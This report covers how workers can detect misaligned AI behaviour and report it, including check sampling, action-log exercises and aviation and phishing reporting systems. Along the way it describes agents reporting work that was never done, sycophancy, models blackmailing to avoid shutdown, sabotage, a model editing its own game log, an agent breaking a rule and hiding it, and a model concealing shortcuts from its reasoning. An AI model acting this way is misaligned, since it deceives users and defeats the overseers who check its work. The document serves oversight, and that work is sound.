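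*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The faults that remain, however, may be harder to catch, because rare errors usually are.

### Reporting work that was not done

In customer-service tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 repeatedly failed to make changes it had promised. The customer would have seen a courteous confirmation, much like the one for a change that went through. Rereading the message wouldn't reveal the failure, but looking up the booking would show within a minute whether the change had been made.

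The cause isn't clear. Training may have rewarded conversations that ended with a satisfied customer, which would be a specification problem, or the model may have missed a step. Evaluation is the more useful subject for someone at work because it covers how many reports to check and what to conclude from them.

If a share p of an agent's "done" messages are false, and a worker checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false message is:

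1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of messages that are false | 20 checked | 100 checked | 150 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 18% | 26% |

A clerk who looks up 20 messages every Friday will almost certainly find a false one in the first week if a quarter of them are false. If only 2% are false, she will find nothing in two weeks out of three, and may reasonably conclude that the agent is honest. At that same 2% rate, ten clerks who each check 15 messages have a 95% chance of finding at least one false message between them. This is one of the better arguments for training many people instead of a few, although it works only if somebody collects what they find. If only one message in 500 is false, all ten clerks would still find nothing about three-quarters of the time.

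The calculation assumes that the clerks choose messages at random and recognise a false one when they see the record. Clerks who check only the messages that look odd will do worse, because a false confirmation usually looks normal.

### Agreeing with the user against the evidence

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, some people's poor survival rankings shaped the advice the assistant gave them. They couldn't have seen this from the advice alone, because each person saw a sensible-looking answer that supported what they already thought. The researchers could detect the pattern because they could compare the advice given to 60 people working on the same kind of problem.

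The same thing could happen inside a company. The sales team asks an assistant whether to launch a product in March and mentions that it wants to. The finance team asks the same question and mentions its doubts. The assistant gives each team a well-argued reply supporting that team's view, and nobody notices the contradiction until the teams bring their replies to the same meeting.

Anyone can notice cruder flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The praise was so excessive that they could recognise the fault in a single reply. Milder flattery would probably have drawn far fewer complaints.

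Both versions can be explained as specification problems, since both can come from rewarding answers that people like. A user can check for this by asking the same question in two fresh conversations, giving their own opinion in one and the opposite opinion in the other. If the assistant's recommendation follows the stated opinion each time, it is poor evidence for either. AI answers also vary by chance, so one reversal proves little, and the user should ideally repeat the pair a few times. Most people could learn this check in five minutes, and it doesn't require access to logs or records.

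This test works less well when there is no single question to repeat. An assistant may agree with a hundred small assumptions over a month of discussing a business plan, and the user would have to know which ones to test.

### Acting beyond the permission given

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in leading models working as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling.

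Sabotage is the clearest case of exceeding permission, because an employer who gives an agent access to its code allows it to change the code only to improve it. The other cases are harder to classify. If an agent helps with a fraud at a manager's request, the manager is misusing the system. An agent that coaches a whistleblower might do some good, but its employer could object that nobody had asked for the coaching.

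The user usually sees finished work and has no reason to look further. Suppose an accountant gives an agent access to her mailbox to arrange meetings. The meetings appear in her calendar at sensible times. If the agent has also forwarded a client's tax return to settle a question about the agenda, her sent-mail folder might show it, but her calendar won't.

Human oversight is the most important subject here. An accountant who gives an AI agent access to her mailbox should first write down what it may do. Afterwards she can compare that list with what it did, using the sent folder, the payment history or the record of files it opened. A course could teach this with a printed log of 30 actions, including two the agent wasn't allowed to take.

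This check depends on a complete record that the agent can't change. The chess experiment shows that this can't be assumed, because o3 edited the file that recorded the game. A clerk can't normally protect a log from an agent, so the IT department or the supplier has to do it.

Limiting what an agent can do is safer than giving it a rule to behave well. The accountant, for example, could have given it access to her calendar but not her mail. Ward claims on his personal website that by summer 2026, behaviour like o3's had involved at least three AI labs and affected real companies that had never agreed to take part. He adds that at every step, the safeguard was something a person could switch off.

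### Behaving differently on unusual or hostile input

The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent built from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, a website for data scientists. The agent seemed to work, but when one of its tools returned an unexpected response, Gemini 3 broke an explicit rule in its instructions, even though nobody was attacking it. Its written reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers, had identified both the rule and a safe alternative, which was to refuse. Its reply to the user didn't mention the violation.

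The post interprets this as deliberate and compares it to scheming, which in AI research means hiding the pursuit of goals the developers didn't intend. The evidence for intent comes from one agent, mainly from its written reasoning, which can be misleading. But the parts that matter to whoever relies on the answer are the broken rule and the incomplete reply, and those don't depend on what the model intended.

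That person would have seen an ordinary reply. The company that sets up an agent writes its instructions and seldom shows them to customers, so the person probably wouldn't have known the rule or noticed that the agent had broken it.

This fault is a robustness problem, and testers can find it by supplying odd inputs on purpose. A tester can make a tool return an empty file, an error message or the same record twice, then read the full log to see what the agent did. Ordinary staff could run a simpler version of this test before launch, on a copy of the system with no real money in it. They know which strange cases come up in their work, such as a customer who pays twice, an order dated next year or a complaint in Polish.

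Handling hostile inputs takes more skill, because attackers keep changing their methods. Peh and colleagues ran an agent overnight, and it resisted every fake instruction they sent. A supervisor who had watched it would have had good reason to trust it with similar messages, but would have learned much less about how it would respond to an attack tailored to it.

### Why reading the model's reasoning is not enough

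Someone who read Gemini 3's reasoning would have caught the broken rule. But an accident at Google shows that workers can't safely rely on asking to see an AI system's reasoning and checking it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. The penalty mostly discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts rather than from taking them.

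Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common.

If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start of training, and the 26% is a rise in their number, the figures are roughly as follows.

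| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | 26% more |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | 10% fewer |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | About four times as many |

A person who relied on the model's reasoning would have counted slightly fewer shortcuts and thought the model was improving. Someone who searched for suspicious words would have thought it was improving a lot. Google found the silent shortcuts because it also checked the solutions, just as entering the French postcode does.

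Google has fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned them about as often at the end as at the beginning. The run was small, though, and didn't contribute to any released model, so the percentages can't be applied to the Gemini that people use at work. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If developers keep to this practice, the reasoning will remain useful to the people who test models.

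The model's reasoning is much less useful to an office worker, who may see only a summary of it, or none, and can't find out how the developer trained the model. A suspicious line in the reasoning is worth following up, but reasoning that looks fine shouldn't reassure anyone. Even a 20-minute course could teach this.

### Long work needs expert judges

The checks so far compare an agent's claim with a fact someone can look up, such as a booking or a sent email. A 20-page market analysis has no such fact to check it against, so whoever judges it has to know what a good analysis would contain.

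In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 of its own tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results against the standard for its human staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts a score like that as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if a person had submitted it.

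Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI ability. An employer choosing between them on that index would not have seen the difference. Epoch found it because its staff graded the work by hand and already knew what they expect of each other.

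In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager reading the report would have seen a clear result with a percentage. To notice the mistake, someone had to check the experiment's settings and know that a model can reach its output limit before it answers.

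This was probably an ordinary error, and Epoch mostly measured skill rather than alignment. In the November research tasks, for example, models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important results. But an agent that deliberately presented a weak result as a strong one would produce a very similar report, and the reader would need the same expertise to notice the deception.

Another AI system can't reliably do the grading instead, since Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. AI does better on simple tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

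Beginners' courses still concentrate on invented facts. After using Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that such a model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. This is one experienced user's impression of one very strong model, and many offices use cheaper ones. If he is right, though, people will have to judge AI work more as they would a colleague's, which requires knowledge of the job that a general course can't teach.

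### What trained workers could catch

The table sorts the faults by where they become visible. Agreement appears twice because its crude and mild versions differ so much. Any fault can move down the table if the worker can't access the record or the agent can alter it.

| Where the fault becomes visible | Behaviour | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| In a single output | Blatant flattery | Almost any user |
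| In a comparison of the report with the record or the real result | Work reported but not done; a task met only in letter; actions beyond permission | Trained workers with access to the record |
| Across many users | Mild agreement with whatever each person thinks | An employer or developer who compares answers; sometimes a user who asks twice |
| Not visible to users | A hidden rule broken after unusual or hostile input | Specialist testers with full logs |

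Blatant flattery is the only misaligned behaviour a person can reliably catch by reading one reply. The American text-message course and the British benchmark concentrate on reading single replies, so even someone who learned everything in them would be poorly prepared for other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Mass training could do the most good for the cases in the second row. Looking up a booking, trying the repaired page and reading a sent-mail folder don't require technical knowledge, and the people who do the work know better than any outside tester what a settled complaint looks like. They need a habit of checking the result instead of the message, and an employer who lets them see the records. People could probably learn this habit in a short course with practice, but none of the training trials described earlier tested this.

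Developers test models for these faults before release, and one could argue that clerks shouldn't have to find them if that testing is done properly. Google's safety report has a section on specification gaming, cheating and "overreach". Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Specialists can run thousands of cases, read complete logs and attack a system in ways that would be unsafe in a working office. There is no good substitute for them when testing for hidden rules, hostile inputs and unmentioned shortcuts.

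A developer may never have tested a model with the instructions, software and customers of the company where a clerk uses it. For example, the developer may not have tried it with that company's refund system, or with a customer who writes in Polish and has paid twice. Workers will also find most faults only after the agent has acted, so their checks protect later customers better than the first. A few days' delay does little harm when a refund hasn't been paid, but it may be too late to reverse a deleted database or a payment to a fraudster, so an employer needs to require approval before the agent takes such actions.

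Workers can help with some faults they can't diagnose themselves. A clerk who sees a strange refund can't tell whether the AI agent followed a hidden instruction in the customer's message, misread the order or used a faulty tool. But if the clerk keeps the message, the time and the agent's reply instead of just correcting the refund, a specialist may be able to reproduce the fault.

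## How a noticed fault becomes a report that someone acts on

A clerk who spots and corrects an AI agent's strange refund has helped one customer. To help the next one, she has to tell someone who can find the cause and change the system. The fault gets fixed only if someone checks that piece of work, recognises the fault and reports it, and the report reaches a person with the skill and authority to act.

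### Fifteen reports from 10,000 faults

The expected number of reports is:

reports = faults × share checked × share recognised × share reported

Each share is a fraction of what is left after the previous step, so the share recognised counts only faults that someone checked. As an invented example, suppose AI agents at many companies produce 10,000 faulty outputs in a month. If people check 5% of them, they look at 500. If they recognise 30% of those as faulty, they notice 150, and if they report 10% of those, they send 15 reports.

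Doubling any one of the three shares raises the number of reports from 15 to 30, and doubling all three raises it to 120. But some shares can rise further than others.

| Share | Starting value | Reports if it doubles | Reports if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 5% | 30 | 300 |
| Recognised | 30% | 30 | 50 |
| Reported | 10% | 30 | 150 |

Courses on judging AI output mainly aim to improve recognition, which has the least room to improve here. Even perfect recognition would add only 35 reports. Such a course could help more with a fault that hardly anyone recognises. If the share recognised were 1%, the 10,000 faults would produce one report every two months, and a course that raised that share to 30% would multiply the reports by 30. A course could also raise the share checked, for example by teaching clerks to routinely open the refund ledger.

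Doubling the number of faults also produces 30 reports, so a manager who sees reports double can't tell from the count alone whether the agent has got worse or the staff have got better at noticing faults.

### Where the chain breaks

Many employees rarely see AI output at work. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to the AI indicator page of Gallup, an American polling company. Daily use was 44% in technology but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries surveyed, so few people regularly see a fault that appears mainly in those seven. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup article from November, reports that frequent users have spent less time searching and writing since they started using AI at work, and that most notice no change in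 mental effort. Neither finding shows how much of the saved time goes into checking AI output.

People probably read more than 5% of the text that AI writes for them. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, in which workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes. Someone who edits a letter has presumably read it, but may not have checked it against the ledger. When an agent pays a refund, there may be no text to edit.

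Editing can also hide a fault. If a worker corrects a wrong figure and carries on, nobody else learns that the AI got it wrong. Reporting the error takes minutes, rather than the seconds needed to fix it, and mostly benefits people she will never meet.

People also stay silent for less practical reasons. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) points to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that somebody else will report the problem. A worker may also blame her own prompt, as the US text-message course encourages her to. If she reports that an agent closed 400 complaints without paying anyone, she may have to admit that she approved the closures.

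An employee who notices a fault may not know whom to tell. Only 26% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI, and even those plans may not include a way to report faults.

A report can still reach someone who cannot act on it. Suppose a shop rents an AI complaints agent from a software company, which built it on another developer's model. The shop's IT department can pause the agent or rewrite its instructions, and the software company can change the agent's tools, but only the developer can retrain the model. If the shop's help desk replies "try rewording your request" and closes the ticket, neither the software company nor the developer learns of the fault.

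### Many weak observers

In the example, a faulty output has only a 0.15% chance of producing a report. A common fault can still become known, because many people each have a small chance of reporting it. The table assumes that the reports are independent and all go to the same place.

| Times the fault occurs | Expected reports | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
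| 100 | 0.15 | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 78% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 15 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last column matters because three similar reports are harder for an investigator to dismiss as user error than a single report.

Now suppose the 10,000 faults occur at 1,000 companies, ten at each, and every company keeps its reports to itself. About 15 reports still arrive, but there is roughly a 90% chance that no company receives more than one. An IT department with a single report would see an isolated oddity and miss the pattern that a developer with all 15 would see.

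Pooling doesn't help with a fault that everyone misses. Suppose half the 10,000 faults are returns deadlines that the agent made up, which checkers recognise 60% of the time. The other half are refunds that the agent promised but never paid, and nobody recognises them because everyone checks the letter instead of the ledger. Average recognition is still 30%, and 15 reports still arrive, but all of them are about deadlines. Ten times as many checkers would still report none of the missing refunds. Mass education could contribute to this problem by teaching millions of people the same incomplete checklist.

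### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach six weeks before and narrowly missed the same mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

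The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in reports voluntarily, and analysts remove anything that could identify them. If a report suggests a wider hazard, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to correct it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA wanted a third party to run the system because it recognised that people would be less willing to trust a regulator that could punish them.

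NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has collected over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. According to *ASRS Database Online*, NASA doesn't verify the reports but passes information to authorities who can investigate. NASA leaves decisions about what to change to others.

In an anniversary newsletter, NASA gives the system some credit for the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits pilots to essential tasks and talk during critical parts of a flight. NASA also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

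The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received more than 100,000 reports in 2023, a record that NASA called a sign of a healthy safety culture. That may be right, but an increase in dangerous incidents could also explain the rise. The safety foundation ACSF (2026) reviewed a similar scheme for business aviation and concluded that the reports show where risk is concentrated but can't yet show how much it has changed.

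AI would be harder to cover this way. A pilot who narrowly misses a mountain usually finds out, has a personal interest in preventing a repeat and can describe the event in terms other pilots understand. The FAA also offers incentives for reporting. By contrast, a clerk may never discover that the refund wasn't paid. Reports about AI could also go out of date sooner, because a developer may replace a model within months, while an airport's surroundings stay much the same for years.

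Participation is also uneven in aviation. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, while mechanics sent 260. A similar system for AI might receive most of its reports from programmers and very few from clerks.

### Phishing reports and phishing training

Many employers ask ordinary staff to report phishing, which is email that tricks people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. They test staff with simulated attacks, so they can measure how many recipients report them. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) covers figures from the security company Fortra for 14 million recipients, of whom only 10.5% reported the simulated email.

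That figure combines all three shares in the formula, because it is the proportion of all recipients who reported the email. If staff reported AI faults equally often, 10,000 faults would produce about 1,050 reports instead of 15. But a phishing email arrives in a person's inbox and often contains visible clues, while an agent's false confirmation looks like a true one.

The best evidence that such reports are useful comes from Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*. They tested 14,773 employees of a large company over 15 months and gave them an email button for reporting suspicious messages. About 10% of the reports of simulated attacks arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months.

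Most of the 7,191 reports of other emails were about harmless messages (3,531) or spam and unwanted newsletters (2,371). Software sorted nearly all of them, leaving staff about 1.5 a day to handle. The effort was worthwhile because in the last five months, 918 reports of real phishing led the researchers to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

Sorting reports about AI would take more work than sorting reports of phishing. Phishing emails from one campaign resemble each other, so software can match them, but the same fault in an AI agent may appear as a missing refund in one office and a missing booking in another.

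People's jobs also affected how much they reported. Employees who used computers for a wide range of work reported 22% of the simulated emails. Those who used one specialised program for repetitive tasks reported 7.6%, less than the 10.2% reported by people who rarely used a computer at work. Many clerks who supervise an agent will probably do so through a single program.

Thanking people for their reports may encourage them to keep reporting. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a bad email went on to report more than those who heard only about their false alarms. But the second group included some people who had reported only harmless emails and who may have been less active or less skilled to begin with, which weakens the comparison.

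Training has a worse record. In the same experiment, employees sent to a voluntary training page after falling for a simulated attack became more likely to fall for another. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. Trained employees fell for simulated attacks only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and over half the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later attacks, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

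Those two trials measured whether people clicked, not whether they reported. In an early result from about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology company, Rozema and Davis (2025) found that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. Their full study, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), covered 12,511 employees and found no significant effect on reporting.

AI training could still succeed where phishing training failed. Phishing training often interrupts people in the middle of other tasks, and attackers design their emails to defeat it. A learner who chooses an AI course may pay more attention, and nobody designs an ordinary agent to fool the clerk who checks it. But the phishing trials are a good reason to measure how people behave at work, instead of assuming that completing a course has changed their behaviour.

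### Where a worker can report an AI fault

The available channels differ in who receives the report and what that person can do about it.

| Channel | Who receives the report | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's internal reporting | A manager, help desk or AI lead | Pause the agent, correct its work, contact the supplier |
| Developer's feedback button or form | The AI company | Investigate and change the model or product |
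| Public incident database | Editors, researchers and the public | Compare cases and warn others |
| EU serious-incident report | A public authority, from the provider | Order corrections or a recall |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | A public authority, from anyone | Look into a possible breach of the Act |

An employer's own channel is usually the best place to report a fault first, because someone there can stop the agent the same day and check the refund ledger. But unless the employer passes on what it learns, the reports it receives stay as isolated as the first airline's warning.

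Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button beside each reply. Clicking it is quick and the rating reaches the developer, but a click doesn't explain what went wrong, and people won't click it when they believe a false confirmation. Training on ratings can also cause faults, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A written form can include more detail, but an employee who attaches a conversation may be sending a customer's private data to another company.

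Public databases pool cases from many organisations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which draws mainly on news reports. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, but most of its entries are also based on published accounts. A fault that one clerk notices is therefore unlikely to appear in either database unless a journalist hears about it.

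The EU's serious-incident rules do the most to make someone act. Article 73 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

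Few faults at work would qualify as serious incidents under the EU AI Act. The legal definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance includes "unexpected behaviors" among possible malfunctions, but the malfunction must still lead to one of those harms. Four hundred unpaid refunds probably wouldn't meet the definition, and the complaints agent probably isn't a high-risk system anyway. The supermarket's ranking of job applicants could qualify if it unlawfully discriminated against parents.

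The European Commission prepared its guidance expecting the reporting rules in Article 73 to apply from August 2026. That date hasn't changed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before then.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that making a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers can report only the incidents they hear about, so this duty also depends on users and employers telling them about faults.

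Anyone who has grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the relevant authority. The AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities handle most others. To find the right authority, a clerk would have to know who built the model behind her company's agent.

### Protection for people who report

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive bans retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. It also requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on its substance within three months.

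This protection covers breaches of the law, but many AI faults aren't illegal. An agent that presents a weak market analysis as a strong one may cost the company using it a lot of money without breaking any law, so a worker who embarrasses her manager by pointing it out may not be protected. Closing 400 complaints without paying refunds might break consumer law, which the directive also covers, but a clerk shouldn't need legal advice before she mentions it.

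Aviation's confidential system is more useful for everyday faults because people can use it to report ordinary mistakes, including their own. An employer could copy this for AI by promising not to discipline anyone who reports a fault promptly, even if they had approved the output. NASA lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the fields in the United States that have developed their own reporting systems.

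### Whether the courses name a channel

None of the national documents scored earlier names a specific place to report an AI fault. The US framework comes closest by telling people to "know how to report issues", but that appears in a sentence about people misusing AI. None of the six skills in the British benchmark or the 21 quiz items in the US text-message course is about reporting. The company courses, which were not scored, may do better.

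European law has a similar gap in training. The European Union's explanation of its amended AI literacy duty mentions "informed decisions regarding the deployment of AI systems" but not reporting faults. Employers that use high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, but the abilities required of the people who oversee those systems include stopping the system, not reporting its faults.

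A national course can't list whom each employer has put in charge of AI faults, but it could include an exercise in which learners find out. The exercise would probably take no longer than the final challenge in the US text-message course.

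## What each group of workers would need to learn

What people need to know about misaligned AI depends mostly on what they can change. Someone who uses a chatbot can reword a request or stop using the tool. Someone who directs an agent can also limit what it does and reject its work. A manager can decide not to buy an AI system, and an engineer can change how the system behaves. A single course for all of them would bore the engineers or confuse the beginners, and would probably leave out the managers' decisions.

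### Four groups and what they should practise

Everyone who uses AI needs to know that a fluent answer can be false, that a system can follow an instruction but miss its purpose, and that a message saying work is finished does not prove that it is. A short test can show whether learners understand the last point. They read eight messages from an AI assistant and say where, if anywhere, they would check before relying on each. For "I've moved your dentist appointment to Tuesday", the right answer is the surgery's own confirmation. A reworded birthday greeting needs no check, so learners who would check everything lose marks.

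Beginners should also see a recorded failure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies the failures that users report when they delegate work to agents, including agents overstepping their authority and giving misleading accounts of what they did. People who had never encountered a failure but thought it plausible rated it as less noticeable than people who had encountered it. Experience may not explain the whole difference, because people only know about the failures they noticed.

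People who direct agents or approve their work need to know when to step in. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, watch it work, and review the result. A course on reviewing results would cover only the last. The skill to test in this group is finding mismatches between an agent's report and its actions.

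They also have to know the work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the supplied checks didn't catch. Programmers who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57% of these faults, and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but it suggests that an experienced payroll clerk may supervise a payroll agent better than an AI enthusiast from another department.

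Managers who buy and deploy agents need to know how much work a reviewer can do. To test this, a trainer could show them a plan in which one employee reviews 400 agent answers a day. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people took nearly four minutes on average to judge one answer from a web-browsing agent. At that pace, 400 answers would take about 25 hours. A manager would pass by rejecting the plan and proposing a workable one, such as checking a sample of the answers or leaving the work with people.

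Engineers who build or adapt systems need theory that the other groups can skip, including how training with a reward can produce the wrong goal and how hostile text can redirect an agent. They could be tested by writing checks for an agent with several planted errors that the existing checks miss. They would lose marks for each error they missed and for each correct version of the agent that their checks rejected.

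The table suggests exercises for each group.

| Group | Specification | Evaluation | Robustness | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses AI | Find a harmful way to obey "clear my inbox" | Ask a question several times, with opposite opinions attached, and count how often the advice changes | Not needed in a first course | Find out who can pause the tool and write that person a three-line report |
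| People who direct agents or sign off their work | Swap instructions with a colleague, who looks for ways to obey them and still fail | Check 20 randomly chosen "done" messages and count the false ones | Give a copy of the agent a duplicate order and a blank attachment | Compare an agent's report with its action log |
| Managers who buy and deploy agents | Describe a result that would improve the dashboard and harm customers | Run two rival agents on 100 past cases before choosing | Repeat those cases after the supplier updates the model | Calculate a reviewer's minutes per case and change the plan if there are too few |
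| Engineers who build or adapt agents | Repair a reward that an agent can collect without doing the job | Write a test that fails an agent for breaking policy on the way to the right result | Hide a hostile instruction in a document the agent reads | Build a stop button, then watch a clerk try to use it |

### A one-hour session with an action log

An action log lists the steps an agent took, as recorded by the software around it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their action logs, using sessions from a collection of 5,851 real work sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Most omissions were probably harmless, since readers don't need to know every file an agent opened. Staff therefore have to learn which omissions matter.

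The study can't show how often the reports were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check claims against the logs, but it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder judged unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from that check. For the same reason, trainers who want to use AI to mark this exercise should write the correct answers themselves.

Suppose 12 people work in a housing association's repairs office. Their AI agent can book contractors for up to £150, message tenants and close repair requests. In an exercise, the staff review two rounds of eight cases. For each case, they get the original instruction, the agent's report, its action log and a page from the booking system. Each round has four faulty cases and four sound ones, but the staff don't know how many faulty cases to expect.

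| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | The trainer explains what the agent may do and how to read a log |
| 6–14 | The group works through one faulty case and one sound case |
| 14–30 | Round one: eight cases, with two minutes for each, including feedback |
| 30–38 | The group discusses which checks exposed the faults |
| 38–54 | Round two: eight new cases |
| 54–60 | Staff see their scores and learn whom to tell about a real fault |

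In one case, the instruction is to find a plumber this week for a leaking tap in flat 12, for no more than £150. The agent reports: "I've booked a plumber for Thursday at 10 and told the tenant." The log reads:

1. Opened the repair request.
2. Searched for plumbers free this week.
3. Opened a quote for £140.
4. Sent a booking for Thursday at 10.
5. Received the reply "slot no longer available".
6. Told the tenant to expect a plumber on Thursday at 10.
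7. Closed the request.

Each person accepts or rejects the work and names the evidence for that decision, which here is line 5. They then turn the sheet over to see the answer. A lucky guess doesn't count, because they have to name the evidence.

The other faults in the round should be of different kinds. In one, the agent pays a contractor £320, more than twice its limit, and leaves the price out of its report. In another, it claims every contractor on its list is certified for gas work, but the log shows it never filtered for certification. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents a tool for checking web agents, gives a similar example of a shopping agent that claims to have met every requirement.

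In the fourth faulty case, the log itself is wrong. It lists three appointments, but the booking system shows two. Something similar happened in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, when a participant read in the log that an agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the browser showed only two.

Some sound cases should look slightly suspicious, because otherwise staff could score well by rejecting anything untidy. For example, a booking might fail and then succeed on the second attempt, or a report might be only four words long.

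Before reading each log, staff should write down what they would expect to find in it if the report were false. Dissanayake and colleagues show why this might help. In 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden fault, programmers made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the fault. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

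The same study is the best evidence for including feedback. Programmers fixed 27.8% of hidden faults in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51.4% in the second. They made about as many checks as before but targeted them better. Every participant got feedback, though, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. The study also measured success by how many planted faults people fixed, which doesn't show whether they became too suspicious of good code.

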